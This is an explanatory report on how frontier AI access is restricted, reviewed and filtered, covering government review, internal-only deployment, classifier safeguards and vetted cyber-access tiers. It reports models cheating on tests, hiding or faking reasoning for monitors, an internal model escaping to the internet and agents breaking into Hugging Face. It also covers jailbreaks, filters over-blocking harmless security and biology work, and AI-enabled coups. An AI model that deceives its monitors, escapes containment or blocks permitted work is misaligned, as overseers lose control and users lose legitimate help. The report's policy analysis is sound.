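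The advantage for large companies is easier to document. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the administration's talks about the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. A start-up training its first closed frontier model cannot plan for a review whose conditions it does not know, while OpenAI can build the 30 days into its schedule. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Axios, 2026).

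### What does secrecy protect?

Defenders of the administration's approach argue that publishing the thresholds would help adversaries and that the government has to act quickly. Both arguments have some merit, but they don't justify as much secrecy as there is now.

A hostile state could learn from a published benchmark which abilities worry American agencies and how well the agencies can measure them. Publication would also make cheating easier. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that developers might try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. For example, a company could train its model to fail the known test questions while keeping the abilities they are meant to detect. Schools keep exam questions secret for the same reason, though they publish the syllabus and the pass mark.

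A list of partners could also help attackers. People got into Mythos Preview in April through a vendor, and a thief who knew every organisation with early access could look for the one with the weakest security. But Anthropic itself named eleven of its first partners, and security companies have commercial reasons to advertise their membership. The danger is probably greatest for small organisations that would not otherwise attract attention. The government could keep those names secret and still publish how many partners there are, which industries they come from and what they had to show to qualify.

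Officials have to act quickly because the head start is short. Ordinary American rule-making, in which an agency proposes a rule and invites comments, often takes more than a year, while open-weight models have caught up in four to seven months. If officials learn on a Friday that millions of people can use a dangerous model, they cannot wait for a hearing, but they can hold one the following week. Urgency is a reason to act before explaining, but by October, four months after the first directive, it was a poor excuse for not explaining.

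Most of the critics are not asking for the thresholds. Protect Democracy says it wants only the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the process for choosing them, not the classified benchmarks. The government's best remaining argument for withholding that information is that companies gave it their customer lists in confidence.

Secrecy also hinders safety research. Protect Democracy points out that independent evaluators studying the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents can't tell whether the government's review tests for such failures. They may be repeating work that officials have done, or wrongly assuming that someone has done it.

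### Would the companies pass the same test?

Developers chose who got their models for months before the government took part, and their choices were not much easier to check than the government's. Anthropic picked its first Glasswing partners without an open application process, saying in general terms that it wanted organisations whose software many people depend on. It did not name the partners that joined in June, and OpenAI did not name its GPT-5.6 partners. Neither company had to explain its decision to the organisations it left out.

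In some ways a company is harder to hold to account than an agency. FOIA doesn't apply to Anthropic, so nobody could have sued under it to get the Glasswing list. The Constitution's limits on political favouritism bind only the government, so a company could probably sell early access at its normal price to one political party and not the other without breaking the law. Companies also have a commercial interest in whom they choose, since their partners may be customers, suppliers or competitors.

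An organisation that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI. That option checks Anthropic's power when several companies sell similar models, as they did by July, but it was a weak check in April, when no other model matched Mythos Preview. If a government clears partners for every leading American developer, an organisation it rejects can turn only to open models. A government can also punish a company that disagrees with it, and no developer can punish its customers on the same scale.

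Companies have sometimes been more open than officials. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident in August and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own analysis the same day. In October Anthropic opened an application process for security teams. Both companies still write the criteria and judge the applications themselves.

When a developer and the government decide together who gets access, the decision can be harder to check than if either had decided alone. If a water company is refused, the developer may tell it that officials decided, while officials may tell it that the scheme is voluntary. In the FOIA case, the government similarly cites the developers' confidentiality as a reason to withhold a list that it helped draw up.

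### Rules for saying no

Most of the proposed remedies would keep some power to restrict models but make its use easier to challenge. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Maldonado also wants Congress to define the authority to shut down a model.

Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their hacking tests classified but publish a rougher screen, based on a model's computing power or capabilities, so developers know whether to expect a review. Officials would need to update the screen regularly. A threshold based on computing power alone would gradually miss dangerous models as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computing power.

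A fair process could start with the government and the developer publishing which organisations may apply for access and how long an answer takes, as Ukraine does for TrophyLab. If a water company were refused, it would get a reason specific enough to act on, such as its failure to require a second proof of identity at login. It could fix the problem and apply again, or appeal to an official who did not make the first decision. If the appeal failed, it could go to court, where a judge could examine any classified evidence privately.

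Each safeguard deals with a different problem. Published criteria make it harder to invent a reason for a decision after it has been made, and an appeal can correct an honest mistake about one applicant. Court review matters most when the government has an interest in the result, as it might with a company it is already in a dispute with.

A rule that restrictions lapse after 30 days would have made little difference in June, because the directive lasted 18 days and GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited preview. A time limit would matter more after the government's review, because the order lets trusted partners keep a model to themselves indefinitely.

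An independent inspector could also check for favouritism without publishing any names. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 equally qualified organisations apply for 20 places, and half of them have donated to the president's party. If officials ignored donations, they would pick about ten donors on average. The chance that they would pick 16 or more is about 1 in 400, so an inspector who found 16 should look more closely. This check requires a record of everyone who applied, which may not exist if places are offered by private invitation. The check would also miss a single favour, such as the one in Conner's example. To catch that, the inspector would have to read the reasons for each decision.

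Several bills in Congress address parts of the problem. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. In August Conner called two newly introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal with some of these issues. Any of the four that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

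Congress can also apply pressure without a new AI law. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 law that the government cited in the FOIA case. That law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and a senior official admitted that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress has been renewing the law for short periods, so lawmakers could ask to see the clearinghouse's terms before the next renewal.

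## Is it safer to keep the strongest models inside the companies that build them?

Keeping a model inside the company that built it stops strangers from misusing it, but it doesn't stop the model from doing damage on its own. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 using models that no customer could yet buy. Keeping models internal also gives a few executives abilities that nobody else has. On 2 December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies should have to release a model before using it to build a better one. His argument is strong for models that their makers can't control, and weaker for models that behave well but would obey a criminal.

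### What employees told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer think it is safe to release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models are far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

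Mills gives two technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing by cheating, even if that means bypassing a safety restriction. Developers also look for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the newest models write less of it, and some have hidden it or written a misleading version for the monitors.

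Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, while others want to stop training new models. A third proposal is to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the company. Customers might still benefit from the business, science or mathematics products the company builds with them.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

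The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge how hard the models are to control. But OpenAI has admitted to at least one such failure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

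### Amodei's waiting period

Patel was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (using AI models to improve the next generation of models).

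Amodei sees the use of AI to develop AI as a matter of degree. For years AI companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

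He therefore suggests a waiting period, in a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could later make the period much longer. The proposal does not require the company to release the model, so the model could remain secret for the whole period.

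Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period is 14 days rather than 60 to 90 because of pressure from investors and competitors.

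Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that the rule would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days if it takes six more generations of Claude before humans lose the ability to stop AI. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, expects even less delay. In his model, a 14-day wait postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days postpones it by about two months. Researchers can presumably keep working with older models during the wait. These are middle estimates from a very wide range. The estimate for the longer wait assumes, generously, that the rule covers every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if a company could avoid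 the rule by calling each upgrade too minor to count.

Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Using his own model, Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues. He welcomes the waiting period but would prefer a longer one and a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research.

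### Patel's amendment

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a waiting period but would start it later. Under this proposal, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days.

Patel considers building a successor the most dangerous use of any model. The AI agents doing this work could poison the next model's training data or leave gaps in the sealed-off computers meant to contain it, and the successor would be able to do everything the current model can and more. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model with customers has even less reason to trust it with this job, just as someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park shouldn't leave it at home with a baby.

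*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on one of the AI Futures Project's blogs, had made a similar case around the end of June. It argued that a future model's goals depend on the model that built it, so a safety check just before public release may come too late. It tentatively advised companies not to delay a release unless they also slow development and internal use.

Patel would let companies delay releasing a newly trained model while they make it honest and build safeguards against its use for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if the public also had access to Fable, which has stronger safeguards.

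Anthropic's release dates show how much the starting point matters. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February. If training ended that day, and Fable 5, which went on sale on 9 June, counts as the public version, the gap between the end of training and public release was about three and a half months.

| Rule | Earliest date Anthropic could have used Mythos to improve later models |
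|---|---|
| No waiting period | 24 February |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | 7 September, or 26 September if the time when Fable 5 was off sale doesn't count |

The 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on sale make up more than half of the wait under Patel's rule. A company could shorten that period by releasing sooner, as Patel intends, but it might then release a model before its safeguards were ready. It could also technically comply by setting a price that almost nobody would pay. A law would have to define a public release and specify which safeguards must come first.

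### Why the gap may grow

Without such a rule, Patel expects the leading companies to stop selling anything close to their best models. Faster progress would widen the gap between internal and public models even if release schedules stayed the same. The Straits Times reports that the research group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If progress becomes twice as fast, a six-month lead over the public model equals what used to be a year's progress.

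Patel thinks the delay will also grow. Before a release, a company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and deal with legal questions. It also trains the model for customers' tasks, such as designing slides, that its own researchers don't need. All this takes effort away from building the next model. Once new models start replacing office workers, each release may anger the public and provoke the government, while internal use would attract less attention.

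Companies may also come to care less about sales. Patel expects them to earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than by selling somewhat more of today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's evidence, a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. In it, the firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. If these figures are right, Anthropic depends heavily on its own models, but they don't show how much better its internal models are than the public ones.

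Companies also face pressure to release a model because they have only a few months to earn back much of its training cost before competitors catch up. Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November, and its new investors will want revenue.

The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models has not grown steadily so far. Fable 5 came out 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos, but in November the company released Fable 5.2 alongside Mythos 5.2. By the end of that month, it had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The pause has no end date, while Anthropic's limit on using a new model for research lasts only 14 days. If the company keeps both policies, its internal models could move steadily further ahead of its public ones.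 But it has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which slows that process.

Laws can widen the gap too. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 attach requirements to releasing a model. SB 53 makes large developers publish a report on a frontier model's risks before releasing the model. A developer can avoid some of this work by keeping the model to itself, although California also requires it to summarize its assessments of risks from internal use. Amodei would have companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either step.

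### Would a safeguard against misuse also stop misbehaviour?

Patel argues that a company has to solve every problem that prevents a safe release before it can trust a model to build its successor. This is true of only some safeguards, because misuse by strangers is a different risk from a model misbehaving inside the company. When a criminal tricks a model into helping with an attack, the model is following instructions. Hardly anyone inside the company would give such instructions, and the main worry there is that the model will do harm that nobody asked for.

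A model can be too risky to sell and still be reasonably safe for its maker to use. If one hostile request in 100,000 gets past its safeguards and the public makes a million such requests, about ten will succeed, while the company's few thousand employees may never make one. But a model used inside the company could slip a flaw into the code that trains its successor. A classifier that blocked every request about pathogens wouldn't detect that, so even a model with perfect protection against criminals could be unfit to build the next one.

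Patel's argument about monitoring is stronger. A model that can hide its reasoning when a customer asks for help with a weapon can probably also hide it while writing training code. Mills's sources described this kind of failure.

Whether internal use is safe therefore depends on why the company is withholding the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what attackers could do with it, and withholding it from attackers directly addressed that risk. If the danger is that a model evades the people testing it, keeping the model internal doesn't remove that danger and may increase it by giving the model access to the company's own systems.

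AdamYedidia argues that a company should take the smaller risk before the larger one, and that releasing a model is less risky than letting it improve itself. This version of Patel's case doesn't require the two risks to be alike. It is persuasive if a failure in AI research could lead to a loss of control over all later models. It is less persuasive if the public version could help someone start a pandemic, because too many people would die before anyone could learn from that mistake.

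### What could companies learn from 90 days of public use?

Public use can reveal faults that a company's testers miss. If nobody saw serious misbehaviour in 100 million conversations, then by a standard statistical rule we could be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 in 100 million. This limit holds only if people would have noticed the misbehaviour and the model's later work resembles those conversations.

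Building a successor model doesn't much resemble answering customers. A model that answers customers honestly might act differently with access to its own training code. AdamYedidia found Patel's essay largely persuasive but doubted that a trouble-free release would show a model was safe to use for AI research.

Patel would allow the public version to refuse some requests, which makes this problem worse. If it refuses to do advanced AI research, the public will never see how the model behaves at the job the company most wants it for. Outside evaluators working inside the company could watch it do that work. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

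A release would still let officials, researchers and voters learn what AI can do while they had time to respond. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that sharing a model only with selected partners misses most of this benefit, because few other people see the model.

### What would rivals learn?

Under Patel's rule, competitors could study a new model for 90 days before its maker could use it to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes faster AI research at other companies as possibly the biggest drawback of public release. Those companies could use the model to do research, or train their own models on its answers.

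Patel's suggestion that models refuse to do AI research would address only part of this problem. It would stop a rival from using the model as a researcher, if the rival couldn't get around the refusals. But the rival could still collect the model's answers to ordinary programming and mathematics questions, as US officials accuse Moonshot of doing with Fable. Advanced AI research would also be hard to distinguish from routine programming, and filters might block independent safety researchers along with competitors.

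Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry, so that no American company gains by ignoring it, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each new generation had to wait 90 days or more, the delays could use up much of that lead. Companies could keep working with older models in the meantime, so they would lose less than the full waiting time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

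### What could a few people do with a model nobody else has?

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to carry out orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They name leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, even in established democracies.

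The report describes three dangers. Institutional leaders could use AI systems loyal only to themselves in place of people who might refuse an order. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people come to rely on, or a few people could gain exclusive access to abilities useful for a coup. Keeping the best model inside one company directly creates that exclusive access. If only a handful of executives can use the model freely, most of the company's own staff can't check what they do with it.

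If an executive had a secret model that could break into a government's communications, officials would not know they needed to defend against it. If the armed forces, the legislature and other companies had similar models, they could look for the weaknesses themselves and might notice an attack in time. Patel also cites the concentration of power inside the leading company as a reason for his rule.

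Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for hidden loyalties. They want governments to oversee frontier AI projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing with multiple stakeholders is narrower than general release, since a legislature, a court and an independent auditor could each have a model that isn't available to everyone.

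Sharing a model does little to limit a company's power if the company can withdraw access whenever it likes. A company planning something illegal could cut off a legislature as quickly as Anthropic cut off Fable 5's users in June. Buying from several suppliers reduces that risk, but it helps less if the same officials decide who may use every supplier's models, because the report's concerns include officials too.

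A company would also keep an advantage after releasing its best model, because it could run far more copies than anyone else. If Anthropic really accounts for a third of all Claude use, probably no customer uses nearly as much. Patel's rule would let the public see what the model can do, but it would not give them as much power as the company.

The report was about future systems, and Mills writes that the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. But a model could help someone stage a coup before it reaches that level, because a coup would not require superhuman ability at everything.

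### Wide access also spreads the power to do harm

The opposite worry is that releasing very capable models gives dangerous abilities to too many people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) doubts whether human institutions are mature enough for the power AI will bring. He has warned for years that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons (Fortune, 2026).

Few people have both the skill to make a weapon capable of mass murder and the wish to use it, and a capable model could supply the skill. If a billion people had the model and one in 100 million wanted to commit mass murder, safeguards would have to stop ten people, however many times they tried. A company that keeps the model internal has far fewer people to watch, although its executives may be able to switch off the safeguards.

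More access can also help people resist misuse of power. For example, a legislature with a good model can check a company's claims. Access helps much less against biological weapons, because defenders can't patch the human body as they can software. But *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that having models refuse dangerous biological requests harms defenders less than having them refuse hacking requests.

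That leaves room for a compromise in which the public gets a model's general abilities, with safeguards on its biological ones. Patel's proposal allows for this. The post tentatively concludes that delaying a release reduces misuse over weeks or months but probably increases it in the long run. If companies release nothing for a long time and then a much stronger model becomes public through a sale or a theft, people will have had no chance to prepare gradually.

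A company's own staff might still have a version of the model without the safeguards placed on the public one. To guard against misuse by executives, someone they can't dismiss would need to see who uses that version and for what.

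## Can access be wide and still controlled?

Access can be both wide and controlled as long as the safeguards work and the developer keeps the weights. Since June 2026, anyone has been able to buy access to a Mythos-class model with filters on its hacking abilities, except for 19 days when it was off sale. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for versions with fewer filters. The filters block some harmless work, mostly in security and biology. Evidence that they prevent misuse comes almost entirely from tests, most of which developers ran or paid for.

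### One model in two versions

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so what separates them is the software around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released on 1 September, explains what happens to a risky request about hacking:

1. A probe, a simple detector that reads the activity inside the model, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model examines the flagged conversations. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block the request.
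3. On most of Anthropic's products, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers a blocked request.

The fallback model largely determines how much hacking help the public can get. Every hacking test Anthropic tried triggered the filters, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well on them as the fallback, Opus 4.8.

Version 5.1 lets anyone search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software runs on a computer. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This distinction works well for commercial software, but attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can.

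Anthropic's biology filter was much broader at first. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and narrow the filters later. A third filter screens for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train a rival model.

### What changed with version 5.2

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds of block, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

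Interventions on medical and biology questions had already fallen by 85% with version 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If both figures measure the same thing, Fable 5.2 would interrupt a biologist about nine times for every 100 interruptions by Fable 5 (100 × 0.15 × 0.6).

Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for help with writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked security requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

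Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or a more lenient filter. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean most of the blocks it removed were false alarms. But its pause on new general releases suggests it doesn't consider the current filters good enough for stronger models.

### What do the filters cost ordinary users?

Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK read this as the false-alarm rate and reported a much higher one in tests of legitimate security work. Both reports could be accurate, because the 5% covers all users' sessions and most people never ask about security. If 4% of sessions concerned security, and the filters interrupted half of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate would be only about 3%, even though security engineers would have about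 half their security sessions interrupted.

Users can also trigger a block with something they didn't write, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes how another public model, Opus 5.5, stopped during a coding session and passed the work to Opus 4.8. Van de Meer went through the application for vetted access the same day.

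The fallback reduces the loss from refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore recovered most of the points lost to refusals. Across the testing firm's whole set of benchmarks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. The fallback would probably help less on a long research project than on exam questions, since a weaker model may do much worse on such a project.

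Fable 5.1's security filters also interrupted work unrelated to security, which lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, to 5.1 points below that of Mythos 5.1 (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*).

The filters do not raise the price. According to Anthropic, Fable and Mythos cost the same, and the price fell with version 5.2 from $10 to $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads, and from $50 to $40 per million that it writes. For some companies, the requirement to let Anthropic keep records for 30 days may matter more than the price.

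### Do the filters stop attackers?

Nobody can count the attacks that filters have prevented, so the evidence comes from people trying to get past the filters. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, and found none. The UK's AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

Anthropic's confidence had grown quickly. As late as 2 June, it wrote that it knew of no developer with strong enough safeguards, but a week later it put Fable 5 on sale. Both versions were offline within three days because of a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. A test that finds no universal jailbreak evidently doesn't rule out a more limited one that officials consider serious.

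*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that, to get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to watch for weaknesses itself, tell officials about malicious use and work on standards for later models. Such monitoring matters because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If the developer keeps records, it can notice the failed attempts and close the account.

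The testing of Fable 5.1 was more encouraging. Two firms hired by Anthropic sent it more than 13,000 requests and got no working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, testers did get an exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much without Fable, which would mean that Fable added little to what attackers already had.

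Users can complain about a filter only if they know it exists. Anthropic tells them when Opus 4.8 has taken over from Fable 5, but at launch Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that made it less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company withdrew it within 48 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

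### Who may use a model with fewer filters?

Vetted access lets people do legitimate work that the filters would otherwise block. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026 alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The programme first relied on automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they work in cyber defence (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*).

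Individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog. The most permissive tier, at first for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can take compiled programs apart to study malware or look for flaws (VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*). Fable blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs.

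Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current three:

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
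| Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff attack systems with permission | Authorised attacks and exploit writing | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | The highest-risk techniques | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in each review |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration number, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. For the two higher tiers, they must also run background checks on staff and control the devices staff use. A small testing firm without well-known credentials can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work for a client.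 In April, start-ups had no such way to join the partner list.

The published rules address several complaints about that list. Applicants know what to prove and roughly how long a decision should take, as they do with Ukraine's TrophyLab. A rejected applicant can keep any lower tier it qualifies for and apply again after seven days. But Anthropic still judges its own decisions, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

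The tiers differ in what they allow. The Hacker News reports a test of Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first request. They still blocked 46 in the Defense tier, so a defender who needs to stage a realistic attack would get little from it. They blocked none in the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

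For those tasks, safety in the Red Team tier therefore depends on choosing trustworthy users and watching what they do. If 200 organisations each filled their 75 places, 15,000 people would have access. If each person had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking access, the invented figure used earlier for Glasswing, the probability of at least one leak would be 95%. Anthropic could close a leaked account, but only after noticing the leak.

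Anthropic attributes slow Red Team reviews to high demand, but its description of the programme does not include the number of applicants admitted. In April, OpenAI announced a target of expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Publishing totals for admissions, refusals and accounts closed for abuse would help outsiders judge both programmes without identifying anyone.

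### Selling a model but holding back one ability

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level on the company's scale. It still put the model on general sale on 3 September, but limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. Ordinary customers could use Astra straight away to write software or analyse data. After Mythos Preview, they had to wait nine weeks for a public model of the same class.

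OpenAI had good reason to be careful, since Astra could break into a simulated network that Mythos 5 had failed to breach. If open-weight models catch up at their usual pace, withholding this ability gives defenders until early 2027 to prepare.

The arrangement resembles Fable and Mythos more than the word "withheld" suggests. A developer can't simply delete hacking ability from a finished model, because it comes from the same weights as the model's programming skill. The developer has to rely on training and filters instead, and if those failed badly, many customers could get the withheld ability at once.

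Agencies and businesses that need a withheld ability in order to repair their own systems mainly need to know when and how they can get it. A company that holds back an ability could publish the conditions for releasing it, such as tests that the safeguards must pass. OpenAI's specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed about two months after Astra went on sale.

### A delay with an end date

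A developer could also announce in advance the date restricted access will end. Security researchers already set such a deadline for individual flaws under a 90-day convention, which Anthropic follows. The deadline pushes the software's maker to fix the flaw, and a wait of about 45 days after an early patch gives users time to install it.

A 90-day limit on Mythos Preview would have expired on 6 July. Security teams outside Glasswing would then have had a model of its class three months earlier than they did. That would have given them a head start of more than seven weeks before GLM-5.3's weights became public, when in fact they had none. Partners would also have had a reason to finish their repairs sooner, because others would soon have the same tool.

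When a restriction is open-ended, an excluded company has to persuade the developer to let it in. A fixed end date shifts that burden to the developer, which has to give a reason for keeping access closed past that date. Anyone can also check whether the developer opened access when it promised to.

But a developer that sets a release date in April doesn't yet know what it will learn in May. If Anthropic had promised in April to release Mythos after 45 days, the release would have been due on 22 May, the day it wrote that no company had adequate safeguards. It would have had to break the promise or release the model anyway. A sensible rule would allow short extensions, each with a published reason, and would end the delay early if attackers got an equally capable model. As the flaw-week example showed, most of the harm from a delay comes from keeping defenders waiting after that point.

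A deadline doesn't ensure repairs either, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows. A developer can also drop a voluntary deadline whenever it becomes inconvenient, so a binding one would need a contract or a law. The closest example among the models discussed here is Z.ai's two-week wait before it published GLM-5.3's weights, which was too short to test the idea.

### Sharing the repairs instead of the model

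Many defenders need a list of flaws and a way to fix them more than they need the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert.

Claude Security has worked this way since 21 August, when its scans began running on Mythos 5. Customers see only the flaws and the suggested repairs, and they can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. A person has to approve every patch. Customers pay the usual rate for computing and don't have to pass the checks for vetted access.

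In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2, which later replaced Mythos 5 in the product, found 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, or about 150 fewer. A customer who gets only the results can therefore benefit from the stronger model.

Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their products, so their customers could get its alerts without learning to use the model. That should suit a small hospital better than applying for access itself. In October, Anthropic started a programme that supplies both models and on-site engineers for power grids, water systems and transport networks.

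OpenAI offers a similar scanner, Codex Security. By OpenAI's own count, reported by SecurityBrief US, the tool has contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws, and over 1,000 open-source projects have received free scans. "Contributed to" may cover anything from finding a flaw to checking someone else's patch, but the first figure does measure repairs, unlike most of the figures for Project Glasswing.

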